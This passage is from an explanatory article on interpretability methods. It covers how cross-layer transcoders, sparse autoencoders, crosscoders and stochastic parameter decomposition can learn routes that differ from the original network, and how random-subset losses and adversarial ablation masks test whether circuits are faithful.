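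The features could also be missing simply because the transcoder is too small. One open cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 2B, listed in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, has about 16,000 features per layer and only about nine active at a time, so it may not have room for some features. A commenter on the study similarly suggested that the example might show only that the transcoder missed a feature in this case. Lange, one of the researchers, replied that the objective encourages such omissions and that they were working on more cases. The most popular quality measures are unlikely to settle the question, since Lindsey and colleagues report that cross-layer transcoders generally score better than per-layer ones on how much of the output their features account for.

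### Whether a wrong route matters if the predictions are right

Another commenter asked for inputs on which the cross-layer replacement of the Boolean network gives a different output from the original. The commenter thought an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about behavior on new kinds of input. Ameisen and colleagues warn that such wrong predictions are possible, because a transcoder with no error on its training data could still have learned a different function and fail on other inputs.

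Lange agreed that a faithful replacement should behave like the original on new data, but argued that faithfulness requires more. Two models might both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs would match on every input, but a description of how one multiplies would be false of the other.

The Boolean network supports parts of both positions. The 16 training inputs are all the possible Boolean inputs, so any new input must include a value other than +1 or −1. The table compares the original network with the handwritten lookup, not with the trained transcoder, which might behave differently.

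| Input (a, b, c, d) | Original network | One-step lookup |
|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, −0.8, 1, −0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2, −1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

The networks agree in the second row because they compute the same function whenever every input lies between −1 and 1. Let p be the distance between a and b, and q the distance between c and d. Neither distance can exceed 2 in this range, so both networks output p + q − 3, or 0 if that is negative. Testing more inputs in this range would never reveal that one network takes two steps and the other takes one. This is a small version of Lange's multiplication example.

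The third row is the kind of case the commenter asked for. With a = 2 and b = −1, e rises to 2, which activates the second-layer neuron even though c and d are equal. The lookup has no intermediate value like e, so it outputs 0. Here the wrong route produces a wrong prediction, but only on inputs well outside the range used in training.

Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as a prediction. Between −1 and 1, the lookup predicts every output correctly but wrongly implies that cutting the link between the layers would do no harm. The two ways of multiplying would also respond differently if someone changed a partial result. A shortcut may therefore be good enough for predicting outputs on familiar inputs, but it is not good enough for monitoring an intermediate step, removing it or checking that the model performs it at all.

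### Changing the penalty

The researchers would prefer to fix this by adding up the lengths of a feature's write vectors instead of taking the length of their concatenation. Writing equally to n layers would then count n times as much as writing to one, rather than √n times. They had not tested this fix when they proposed it.

Hansen, who commented on the study, had tried it while training cross-layer transcoders for the Qwen 3 models. It made little difference to how active features were spread across layers, and it widened the range of write strengths, which made the constant inside the tanh harder to set. Hansen suggested that adding a term that penalizes write strength directly might help.

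The tanh may explain the disappointing result. In the earlier example, adding up the lengths raises the shortcut's penalty for writing to four layers only from tanh(2) = 0.96 to tanh(4), which is just under 1. Four separate features still have a total penalty of 3.05, about three times as much. The change works better when the values inside the tanh are small. If each write contributes 0.1 instead of 1, the shortcut's penalty rises from 0.20 to 0.38, close to the 0.40 for separate features. Applying tanh to each write separately and then adding the results would make the two penalties equal at any size.

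The researchers also suggest penalizing large differences in the number of active features between layers, although this could make a transcoder learn spurious features for a layer that does very little. Rewarding features that track the original neurons would address faithfulness more directly. Another option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers would cut the number of layer-to-layer connections from 3,240 to 390, and training would take much less compute. However, a feature could still skip steps within its five layers.

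An even spread of active features across layers would not prove that any of these changes had worked, because a transcoder can use features in every layer and still connect them wrongly. A more direct check is to train a transcoder on the Boolean network with the new penalty and see whether it learns a second-layer feature that takes e, f, g and h as inputs.

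## Training methods that keep one layer from correcting another's errors

Replacement layers can learn to correct one another's errors when they are trained only to match the original network's final output. Training does not reward these corrections if each replacement receives the original network's activations as input and has to match the output of the layer it replaces, because errors in earlier replacements then change neither its input nor its target. The drawback is that each replacement has a limited number of features and must use some of them for details that hardly affect the network's output.

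In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) examined the direction along which activations entering the eleventh of GPT-2 Small's twelve layers vary most. When they replaced the value along this direction with its value from other text, at every token except the first, the model's predictions barely changed (a KL divergence of 0.01). An autoencoder trained to match the activations still reproduced the direction accurately, and 593 of its features formed a cluster pointing away from it. An autoencoder trained on the output and later layers had only two features in that cluster. The 593 features are roughly 2% of those the first autoencoder used, so this direction accounts for only a small part of the extra capacity needed to match activations.

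### Matching the output and the later layers

Braun and colleagues compared three ways of training a sparse autoencoder. They inserted one autoencoder at a time into GPT-2 Small and kept the network's own weights fixed. Let a be the original activations at layer l, â the autoencoder's reconstruction, and aₖ and âₖ the activations at a later layer k without and with the autoencoder. The losses are:

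- Local: ‖a − â‖² + sparsity penalty
- End-to-end: KL divergence between the two outputs + sparsity penalty
- End-to-end with downstream matching: the end-to-end loss + β/(L − l) × the sum of ‖aₖ − âₖ‖² over later layers

The sparsity penalty grows with the total activation of the features, L is the number of layers, and β sets how much the later layers count.

When only one autoencoder is inserted, there is no other replaced layer to correct its errors. But the autoencoder could still produce the right output by another route, for example by using a later layer's response to a pattern that the original network never produces. Suppose the residual stream holds two numbers, (2, 0), the later layers pass them on unchanged, and the output is their sum. An autoencoder that returns (0, 2) has an end-to-end error of 0. Its local squared error is 4 + 4 = 8, and the downstream terms measure the same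 error of 8 at every later layer.

For a detailed comparison, the researchers chose three autoencoders at the seventh layer that damaged the model's predictions by similar amounts.

| Loss | Active features per token | Features in use | Rise in cross-entropy | Length of reconstruction relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 | 0.92 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 | 0.31 |
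| End-to-end with downstream matching | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 | 0.56 |

The local autoencoder needed about twice as many active features as the other two, which supports the claim that it uses capacity on detail that doesn't affect the output. The end-to-end autoencoder needed the fewest, but it left the activations at every later layer much further from the original ones. With downstream matching, the errors at later layers were almost the same as the local autoencoder's.

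Part of the end-to-end autoencoder's error was in scale. GPT-2 rescales the stream before each layer uses it, so a reconstruction less than a third as long as the original can still lead to a similar output. The shorter length changes the computation, though, because whatever later layers add is now larger relative to the rest of the stream. When Braun and colleagues rescaled the activations before comparing them, the end-to-end methods did much better, but the overall pattern remained.

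The end-to-end autoencoder also learned quite different features when retrained with another random seed, while the other two learned similar features each time. Bushnaq and colleagues later found the same contrast in transcoders. When they matched each feature to its closest counterpart from another run, the cosine similarity averaged 0.81 for per-layer transcoders trained to match activations and 0.44 for those trained on the final output. They had trained the output-matching transcoders one layer at a time, so the disagreement cannot come from replaced layers correcting one another. Even a single replaced layer can produce nearly the same output with many different sets of features. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give such comparisons, since a network may have many equally good decompositions.

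Downstream matching is a good compromise for a single autoencoder, although it took more than twice as long to train as the local version (11.4 hours against 4.75 on one GPU). It still lets the network's own layers correct some errors, because the loss ignores the autoencoder's error at its own layer and so does not penalize an error that the next layer removes. Braun and colleagues also warn that the downstream terms may bring back some features that matter little to the output.

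Training several replacements together on the downstream terms could teach one to correct another's errors. In the earlier two-layer example with a residual stream, the stream should go from 1 to 4 to 8, but the first transcoder leaves it at 2. A penalty on the stream after the second layer rewards the second transcoder for adding 6 instead of the correct 4, which brings the stream back to 8. Training each transcoder to match its own layer's write, with the original activations as input, removes this reward because the second transcoder's target is 4 whatever the first one outputs.

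### Replacing one layer at a time

A different approach keeps the comparison at the final output but changes which layers are in place when training makes it. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, introduced a loss of this kind for an earlier version of the parameter decomposition described above. A subcomponent with causal importance g on the current input gets the mask

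m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays fully on. With g = 0, its mask can be anything from 0 to 1, and with g = 0.4 and r = 0.5 the mask is 0.7.

Training compares the masked network's output with the original's in two ways. The all-layers loss masks every matrix at once. The layerwise loss masks one matrix, leaves the others as they were, and averages the result over all L matrices:

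layerwise loss = (1/L) × the sum over l of D(output with only matrix l masked, original output).

D is a measure of the difference between outputs, such as KL divergence. Two other terms push the subcomponents to add up to the original weights and the causal importances to be small.

A decomposition can have compensatory errors even if its parts add up to the original weights. In the earlier chain, the network computes h = 2x and then 3h. A decomposition could split the 2 into 1 + 1 and the 3 into 6 − 3, then treat the second part of each as unimportant. With both of those parts switched off, the network computes h = x and then 6h, which gives the correct output from the wrong intermediate value. For an input of 1, the correct output is 6, but masking only the first matrix gives 3 and masking only the second gives 12. The layerwise loss penalizes both errors because it masks one matrix at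 a time, so neither error can cancel the other.

Random masks also help even without a layerwise loss. The output is exactly 6 if r is 0 for both unimportant parts, but training draws a separate r for each. The output is then (1 + r₁)(6 − 3r₂), and its squared distance from 6 averages 4. The errors cancel exactly only for particular pairs of masks, so a loss that averages over many pairs discourages this cancellation.

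*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* introduced the layerwise loss for a different reason. Masking every subcomponent at random makes the all-layers loss noisy. The paper says that adding the layerwise loss should not substantially change the best possible solution, because the layerwise cases are all-layers cases in which r is 1 everywhere except in one matrix. That is reasonable for a decomposition with no error. When some error is unavoidable, the choice of loss affects where the error goes, as the example in the next subsection shows.

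The method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks. One network used 51 neurons in three successive MLP layers to compute 102 simple functions, so each function depended on neurons in more than one layer. The method found a separate subcomponent of the input weights for each function in all three layers, but results for the multilayer networks varied with the random seed. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, adapted the method to transformers and recovered the expected two-step circuit in a toy model that continues repeated patterns. This result is encouraging because a replacement that skipped a step would have missed the circuit. But in both studies the researchers knew what to look for, and the networks were far simpler than a language model.

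The main practical problem with the layerwise loss is compute, because it requires a separate run of the network for every matrix. The number of runs per training step therefore grows with depth.

### Replacing a random subset of layers

Bushnaq and colleagues replaced the two losses with one that covers both cases and many in between. At each training step:

1. For every token in the batch, draw a whole number k from 1 to L, each equally likely.
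2. Choose k of the L weight matrices at random.
3. Draw random masks for the subcomponents of those matrices and leave the other matrices as they were.
4. Run the network once and compare its output with the original's.

The four-layer model has 24 weight matrices, so the layerwise loss would need 24 masked runs per training step. The random-subset loss needs one, the same as the all-layers loss. Over the 400,000 steps of the main training run, the random-subset loss needs 400,000 masked runs instead of 9.6 million.

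Because k is drawn first, training regularly masks very few matrices or nearly all of them. With 24 matrices, exactly one is masked in 1/24 of draws, and all of them are masked in another 1/24. If training instead flipped a coin for each matrix, it would mask all 24 only about once in 17 million draws, and would almost always mask around half of them. Drawing k first also means that training often masks only one of two compensating matrices. For any given pair, the chance of this is (L + 1)/(3L), which is 35% for 24 matrices and never falls below a third however deep the network is.

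To see what the loss does, take the replacement that computes x and then 6h, with an input of 1 and squared error as the measure. There are two layers, so k is 1 or 2 with equal probability. The first layer alone is replaced with probability 1/4, giving 3 instead of 6 and an error of 9. The second alone is replaced with probability 1/4, giving 12 and an error of 36. Both are replaced with probability 1/2, with no error. The expected loss is

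9/4 + 36/4 + 0/2 = 11.25,

while a loss that always replaces both layers is 0. More generally, if the replacement multiplies by α and then by β, replacing both layers gives no error whenever αβ = 6. The random-subset loss is zero only when α = 2 and β = 3, as in the original network.

Real replacements always have some error. Suppose the first replacement is stuck at h = x, perhaps because it has too few features, and training can change only the second. The table shows the outputs for three possible second layers, and then the three losses when each replacement is complete.

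| Second layer | First replaced | Second replaced | Both replaced | All-layers loss | Layerwise loss | Random-subset loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6h | 3 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 22.5 | 11.25 |
| 4h | 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 6.5 | 5.25 |
| 3h | 3 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 4.5 | 6.75 |

The all-layers loss is lowest when the second layer is 6h, which fully compensates for the first layer's error. The layerwise loss is lowest at 3h, the true second step, but it doesn't measure how badly the two replacements do together. The random-subset loss is lowest at 4h, which compensates for part of the error. Training on random subsets therefore reduces compensation without eliminating it, and the amount left depends on the size of the unavoidable errors. Someone who trains this way should still test the layers singly and together.

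According to Bushnaq and colleagues, combining the all-layers and layerwise losses had worked better than using either alone because the combination covers more varied ablations. The random-subset loss covers an even wider range. This variety may partly explain why their decomposition scored similarly in the single-layer, clean-input and error-propagating tests, but they list no training run without the random subsets. Training transcoders on random subsets would show whether the variety is enough to stop one transcoder from correcting another's errors.

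Bushnaq and colleagues did not train the main run on hidden activations, because some of the activity in a layer is only interference between features that share directions, and a good explanation need not reproduce it. The mean squared error of those activations was 0.41, fairly close to the 0.33 in a run that also trained on them. This would be surprising if the decomposition relied on a very different route from the original network's. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) has since used losses based on random and adversarial ablations to train decompositions of larger models, including Qwen 3 8B.

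None of these losses is designed to find backups in the original network. In the earlier max(a, b) example, either component is enough, so training can assign high causal importance to one and low importance to the other, and the penalty on causal importance favors this. A low causal importance therefore doesn't prove that a component is useless to the network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* also notes that, because of self-repair, a subcomponent can count as causally important on an input even though the network could still produce the output without it.

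### Hiding layers from a feature that reads several

Stochastic layer masking also removes layers at random during training, but its purpose is to make the features in a crosscoder depend on more layers. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that takes in the activations of several layers at once and reconstructs all of them from a single set of features. Researchers use crosscoders to find features that persist across layers. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) designed the method after finding, in *fmxcoders*, that most features in standard crosscoders depend on only one or two layers.

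They measure dependence with functional coherence. They set each layer's activations to zero in turn at the crosscoder's input and record the average relative change in a feature's activation. The score is the sum of these changes divided by the largest one. For example, if zeroing one layer changes a feature by 80%, zeroing each of two others changes it by 40%, and zeroing the rest has no effect, the score is 1.6/0.8 = 2. With eight layers, the score ranges from 1 for a feature that depends on a single layer to 8 for a feature that depends equally on all of them.

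In a standard crosscoder for Pythia-410M, the score averaged about 2, but the same ratio computed from the sizes of the features' output weights averaged more than 7. A feature can therefore write to nearly every layer while taking almost all its information from one or two.

For each token, stochastic layer masking sets each layer's activations to zero with probability p before the crosscoder reads them. The crosscoder still has to reconstruct the true activations of all eight layers, including the masked ones. At p = 0.05, at least one layer is masked for about a third of tokens. A feature that reads only one layer fails whenever that layer is masked, which increases reconstruction error. A feature that reads several layers mostly avoids this problem.

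Demou and colleagues combined the masking with factorization, which makes all features build their weights for each layer from shared patterns. In Pythia-410M, functional coherence roughly doubled with both changes but stayed near 2 with factorization alone. They explain that each feature in a standard crosscoder has separate weights for each layer, so masking cannot easily extend a feature to layers the feature does not already use.

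In Pythia-410M, increasing masking from p = 0 to p = 0.1 raised the reconstruction error by about 5%. It also lowered the average score by up to 14 points out of 100 on a test of how well a single feature can identify a text's category. For Gemma 2 2B, the average score on this test was 51.2 with a standard crosscoder. Factorization alone raised it to 81.9, but adding masking at p = 0.05 reduced it to 73.0.

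The researchers also used a language model to classify features by whether they represented meaningful concepts. For Gemma 2 2B, 3,319 of the new method's 16,384 features were classified as meaningful, compared with 405 in a standard crosscoder. High-coherence features included one for US states and cities, while the lowest-scoring features included detectors for digits and closing brackets. The two crosscoders differ in both factorization and masking, so the comparison does not show how much masking contributed. The experiments covered only eight middle layers of each model, with one training run per variant.

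This method does not protect against compensatory errors. Its training never compares the model's final outputs, and it rewards the crosscoder for filling in a hidden layer from the others. The layerwise and random-subset losses instead use original layers in place of some replacements, so that a replacement has to work without help from other replacements.

### When the training decides how spread out a feature looks

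A crosscoder trained with layer masking tends to learn features that are spread across layers, even when a single layer did the computation. Suppose one layer computes a value y and the residual stream carries it unchanged past all eight places where the crosscoder reads. One feature could read y from a single place, and another could average the eight copies. Without masking, both reconstruct y perfectly. If each layer is masked with probability p = 0.05, the feature that reads one copy misses y on 5% of tokens, so its mean squared error is 0.05y². The averaging feature loses an eighth of y for each masked layer, so its mean squared error is about 0.008y². Training therefore favors the averaging feature, which has a functional coherence of 8, over the single-copy feature, which has a coherence of 1, even though the network computed y in one layer.

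In Pythia-410M, the coherence score depended strongly on how the crosscoder was trained. When Demou and colleagues raised p from 0 to 0.1, average coherence rose from about 2 to about 4. The network was the same throughout, so the increase cannot reflect a change in how it stores or computes anything. Cutting the crosscoder's parameters to an eighth, without masking, left average coherence between 1.5 and 2.1. A high score shows that the crosscoder can read related information at several layers, but it is weak evidence that the network spreads the computation across them or would still have the information if one layer failed.

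A low score near 1 from a standard crosscoder does not show that only one copy of y is present. Without masking, the loss does not distinguish a feature that reads one copy from one that reads all eight.

Parameter decomposition favors mechanisms that sit in a single layer. Each subcomponent belongs to one matrix, and training penalizes every subcomponent that it marks as important. A mechanism spread over three layers needs at least three important subcomponents, while one confined to a single matrix may need only one. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* acknowledges this bias and suggests looking for losses that reduce it. The penalty may be part of the reason a decomposition assigns a computation to one layer.

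Findings that go against a method's bias deserve more weight. In the toy network with three MLP layers, parameter decomposition found mechanisms spread over all three despite the penalty. A crosscoder feature that still depends on one layer after heavy masking is also informative, although training may have failed to find copies elsewhere. Anyone who reports that a feature spans several layers should give its coherence at more than one value of p, including 0. A stronger control would be to train a crosscoder the same way on a small network where a single known layer computes the feature, and count how many layers the crosscoder feature spans.

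## Testing a circuit against the worst choice of ablations

The usual test of a circuit is to ablate everything outside it at once and see whether the behavior remains. If it does, the circuit is enough to produce the behavior, but the parts outside it may still matter, because their effects can cancel each other out.

Suppose a network's output is the sum of a base part, which adds 2, and two other parts, which add 5 and −5.

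| Part adding 5 | Part adding −5 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | 2 |
| Off | Off | 2 |
| Off | On | −3 |
| On | Off | 7 |

A circuit containing only the base part passes the usual test, because the output is still 2 when both other parts are off. But turning off either one alone changes the output by 5.

Common scores miss this problem. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses two. Let m(M) be the full model's performance, m(C) its performance with everything outside circuit C ablated, and m(∅) its performance with everything ablated. Then

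faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

which should be close to 1. Completeness is the same ratio after ablating the circuit and keeping the rest, and it should be close to 0. (Wang and colleagues' completeness test is a different measure.) If ablation sets a part to zero, the circuit in the example has a faithfulness of (2 − 0)/(2 − 0) = 1. Ablating the circuit leaves 5 − 5 = 0, so its completeness is 0. Both scores are perfect.

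Automated searches for small circuits give such cancellations many chances to occur, since twenty candidate parts already form more than a million possible sets.

### Requiring every combination to work

Bushnaq and colleagues' stricter condition for parameter decomposition requires the output to stay the same under any combination of full or partial ablations of the unimportant subcomponents. In the example, halving only the part that adds 5 gives −0.5, so both cancelling parts are important under this condition.

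Their main argument for this condition is that a lookup table would satisfy a weaker one. For every training input, someone could invent a component that produces the network's output on that input and mark it as important only there. A leftover component, never marked as important, would make all the components sum to the original weights. If the test keeps only the important component on each input, this decomposition scores perfectly, even though it can be built without looking inside the network.

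For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by 2 and is trained on the inputs 1, 2 and 3. The lookup table has three components that each multiply by 2, one for each input, and a leftover component that multiplies by −4. On the input 3, the important component alone gives 6, and so do all four components together. With only the important component and one other input's component on, the output is 12, so the stricter condition rejects the lookup table.

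The condition also makes it possible to combine explanations of different inputs. In the lookup table, the explanations for inputs 1 and 3 each use one component, but together the two components multiply by 4, which is wrong for both inputs. When the condition holds, adding one explanation's components to another does no harm, because unimportant components can be on or off.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether their method splits general mechanisms into specialized ones. They varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the number in their main decomposition. Each time, between 6,500 and 7,000 were active at least once per million tokens. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all the extra features they had. But the researchers saw the same pattern in models they decomposed with random masks alone, so this result doesn't show that searching for the worst masks is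 necessary.

### Searching for the worst masks

Nobody can test every combination, so Bushnaq and colleagues search for a harmful one. They use the same mask as in random masking,

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where g is a subcomponent's causal importance. But instead of drawing r at random, they choose it by gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts r in whichever direction increases the error. The search is called an adversary, and the resulting masks are adversarial masks. To evaluate a decomposition:

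1. Calculate g for every subcomponent on each token in a batch of texts.
2. Give each subcomponent a starting value of r between 0 and 1, and use the same value for every text in the batch.
3. Run the masked network and measure the KL divergence between the original predictions and the masked ones.
4. Calculate how the divergence would change if each r increased slightly. Move each r in the direction that increases the divergence, resetting any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1.
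5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a fixed number of times, then report the divergence.

The search can change only the subcomponents that the decomposition treats as less than fully important, because the others always stay on.

In the example with parts adding 5 and −5, suppose g is 0 for both. The output is then 2 + 5r₁ − 5r₂, and its squared error is 25(r₁ − r₂)². If the search starts at r₁ = 0.6 and r₂ = 0.5, the error is 0.25. With a step size of 0.05, the first step moves the values to 0.85 and 0.25, which raises the error to 9. The second step moves them to 1 and 0, where the output is 7 and the error is 25.

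Random masks would also have exposed this pair, with an average squared error of about 4.2. They are much less useful when the damage depends on a particular choice among many parts. Suppose 600 unimportant parts each add 0.01 to the output and 600 others each subtract 0.01. With random masks, the total typically shifts by about 0.1, because the positive and negative effects mostly offset each other. Keeping all the positive parts and removing all the negative ones would shift it by 6, but random sampling has practically no chance of drawing that combination.

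The same gap appears in the four-layer language model. The main decomposition had a KL divergence of 0.24 under random masks on random subsets of the weight matrices, and 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search. Bushnaq and colleagues had trained this decomposition with adversarial masks. When they trained without adversarial masks, the search could find masks with "worse-than-random" loss.

A new search at every training step would take too much compute, so training keeps one set of r values across batches and updates them three times per step. Evaluation starts a new search for each batch because the values used in training might get stuck at a point where they do little damage.

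### "The princess lost her crown"

After "The princess lost", the four-layer model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find the circuit for this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the subcomponents fixed and recalculated only their causal importances. They rewarded a high probability for "her" and penalized causal importance, so that each subcomponent would drop out at the token positions where it wasn't needed for this word.

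They did this once with every unimportant part switched off and once with a mixture of random and adversarial masks. The table shows the probability of "her" when they tested the two resulting circuits.

| Circuit | Only its parts kept | Random masks on the rest | Adversarial masks on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 parts, found without an adversary | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 parts, found with an adversary | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

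The search found a combination of the remaining parts that nearly eliminates the six-part circuit's prediction, although the circuit does very well on the usual test. A 14-part circuit found with random masks also fell below 0.0005. The six-part circuit is nonetheless easy to interpret. Four parts carry the information that the subject is female from "princess" to "lost", and two respond to the verb and promote pronouns. The same six parts also predict "her" for "The lady lost her crown".

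They attribute this to the six parts promoting "her" without suppressing routes that lead to other words. Suppose the circuit adds 4 to the logit of "her", a general preference for male pronouns adds 6 to "his", and a part that responds to "princess" subtracts 5 from "his". In the intact network, "her" beats "his" 4 to 1. With only the circuit on, "her" wins 4 to 0. If the search also keeps the preference for male pronouns but removes the part that suppresses it, "his" wins 6 to 4.

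Some evidence supports such a preference. The researchers found another six-part circuit for "The prince lost his crown". When they ran it on the princess prompt, it predicted "his", which suggests that the model defaults to male pronouns unless something counteracts them. However, they did not work out what all 150 parts do, so they have not shown which ones suppress the alternatives.

The six-part circuit is smaller than the 150-part one partly because the penalty on causal importance was about 11 times as strong. Bushnaq and colleagues also see a sign of unfaithfulness in the fact that small circuits often outscore the full model, but they had rewarded a high probability for "her" rather than one close to 0.586. The 150-part circuit also outscored the model.

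A second case is more convincing. On the prompt "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Pruning left 14 parts without an adversary and 158 with one, though the penalties differed only by a factor of two. Adversarial pruning with the stronger penalty still left 162 parts for the same prediction one letter earlier, after "u".

The researchers then removed the layer 1 attention outputs at "v" from the 158-part circuit. In the usual test, which keeps only the remaining parts, the probability of ">" stayed at about 1.000. Under adversarial masks, it fell to 0.021. Removing the same outputs from the original model lowered it to 0.015. Of the two circuit tests, only the adversarial one indicated that the model relies on these outputs.

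### Circuits in other studies

Bushnaq and colleagues think the same fault probably affects a large share of published circuits, because most methods for finding them use no adversary. Their argument applies to any method that keeps a chosen set of parts and removes the rest together. But their direct evidence comes from a few prompts in one small model, and they did not run the adversarial test on anyone else's circuits.

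Related problems also appear without an adversary. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained models in which most weights are zero, extracted small circuits from them, and tested each circuit by mean-ablating everything outside it. They also tried part of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces activations with any others the explanation treats as equivalent. The circuits had much more trouble passing this test, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits are not as faithful as possible.

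*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated this work on small models trained on simple stories. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after text such as "when rita went to the woods". Drori then changed the right answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female names, which makes no sense as English. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 parts that gave these answers with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 parts for the real task. A good score on a task is therefore weak evidence that the original model contains a mechanism for it.

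The final normalization is part of the explanation. Pruning had shrunk the residual stream, so the normalization amplified the parts that remained. Holding the normalization at its original values led to much larger circuits. These circuits worked better on new kinds of prompts in the larger of the two models that Drori compared, but worse in the smaller one.

We can also search for the worst inputs instead of the worst masks. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) tested circuits for three well-known tasks, each on a million pairs of inputs. One input in each pair was the prompt, and the other supplied the activations for the parts outside the circuit. Each circuit did far worse on its worst pairs than on average, so a circuit with a good average score can still fail to explain the network's behavior on some inputs.

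### How strict the test should be

The main objection to a worst-case search is that it can turn harmless noise into a large error. A network can hold more circuits than it has neurons if the circuits share neurons and few of them are active at once. The inactive circuits then add small, unrelated effects to the computation, known as interference. Most people would say the network is not using these circuits. But if the 1,200 small effects in the earlier example are interference, a search could shift the output by 6 by keeping the positive ones and removing the negative ones.

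Bushnaq and colleagues accept this objection and conclude that complete robustness is too strict. They instead use the same r for every text in a batch. If the signs of the 1,200 effects vary independently from text to text, a choice that shifts one text by 6 will typically shift another by only about 0.2. Two parts that really do cancel, adding 5 and −5 on every text, would still cause an error of 5 throughout the batch. People would also use a decomposition in a similar way in practice. Someone who edits a model to remove its knowledge of biology, for example, will apply the same changes to many texts.

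This remedy wasn't available for the princess prompt, which was a single text. The researchers instead let the search control only subcomponents that the original decomposition had marked as important somewhere on that prompt, and gave the others random masks. This keeps the search from using most inactive circuits, but it could still exploit interference among the hundreds of subcomponents that remain. The probability below 0.0005 may therefore overstate how much of the real computation the six-part circuit leaves out. The search also ran for only four steps, and the 150-part circuit might do much worse under a longer one.

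A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online publication on interpretability, reports interference in a trained transformer. It examines virtual weights, the effective connections between parts of the network in different layers. Removing the least effective 70% of them raised the model's loss by only 0.01, which supports the view that much of what a network contains hardly affects its predictions. But the researchers removed those weights together, so the result doesn't show how much damage removing the worst subset could do.

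Other tests restrict the values of the omitted parts differently. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, make the most lenient choice and set each removed part to the constant that does the least damage. Their method found smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier ablation methods did. Optimal ablation measures how well the model can do without the information a part carries. It does not test whether the part's usual effect can safely be ignored, because the chosen constants may make up for whatever is missing.

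Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a circuit patching-robust if its output stays close to the network's whenever the omitted parts are set to values they could all take on a single input within a chosen range. They use software that can prove this for the whole range, not just for sampled inputs, and have applied it to standard vision models. Because all the values must come from the same input, two omitted parts that always cancel in the network also cancel in this test.

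A toy example from Hadad and colleagues shows how much this choice can change the circuit. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and combines the values of six parts with XOR, so the output is 1 when an odd number of parts are 1. One part copies x₂, two copy x₁, two compute x₁ XOR x₂, and the last is always 0. Each pair cancels, so the output is always x₂. They give the first part alone as the smallest faithful circuit. Under the stricter condition, five of the six parts matter, because removing just one copy of x₁ gives the wrong output whenever x₁ is 1.

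The table compares the tests on the parts that add 5 and −5, when the proposed circuit contains only the base part.

| What happens to the omitted parts | Output | Does the test expose them? |
|---|---|---|
| Both set to zero | 2 | No |
| Each set to the least damaging constant | 2 | No |
| Both take values from the same input | 2 | No |
| Random masks | Usually between −3 and 7, but not 2 | Yes |
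| Adversarial masks | −3 or 7 | Yes |

The right choice depends on what the circuit is for. Parts that always cancel each other out make no difference if a researcher only wants to predict the intact network's output, but leaving them out of the circuit is dangerous if the researcher plans to edit or remove individual parts.

The answer also depends on what counts as one part. The two cancelling parts could be halves of a single mechanism that adds nothing overall. If one mask m controls both, the output is 2 + 5m − 5m = 2 for every value of m, so the test finds no error. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their test is stricter than their definition requires, because they mask each subcomponent separately and group subcomponents into larger components only afterward. They don't know whether this matters much in practice.

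### How well the decomposition itself does

The four-layer model's decomposition withstands a short search but not a long one. Bushnaq and colleagues ran the shared-mask test on a batch of 128 texts of 512 tokens each.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave equal probability to all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the masked model is therefore much worse than this uniform guess. It gives almost no probability to tokens that are likely under the original model, even though the search changed only what the decomposition had marked as less than fully important.

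Interference is less likely to explain this failure than the failure on the princess prompt, because the masks were the same for every text. But 128 texts are a small sample, and the search could adjust tens of thousands of values, so some of the damage may still be specific to this batch. Applying the same masks to new texts would help to show how much. If the damage carried over, the decomposition would have a systematic fault.

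The researchers expect that better training could make decompositions substantially more robust, but they do not know how much robustness is necessary. They suggest basing this on which ablations people are likely to make and on which texts. A decomposition would be good enough if those ablations rarely broke it. This test is reasonable for planned edits but harder to apply when the purpose is to understand a whole network, since nobody can list in advance all the combinations that matter.

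Without an agreed threshold, a claim that a circuit is "adversarially robust" means little unless it is reported with the number of search steps, the step size and the number of texts that shared each mask. Reporting the error at several search lengths, as in the table, is more informative than reporting a pass or fail.

### Whether a failed circuit is wrong or only incomplete

A failed test contradicts the claim that everything outside the circuit is irrelevant, at least for the combinations the search could choose. It does not show that the parts inside the circuit do nothing. In the princess case, the six parts correspond almost exactly to the strongest routes in the 150-part circuit. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed one of the six parts, an attention output in the last layer, the original model's top prediction changed from "her" to "his". The six-part circuit is therefore best described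 as a real part of the mechanism, but not all of it.

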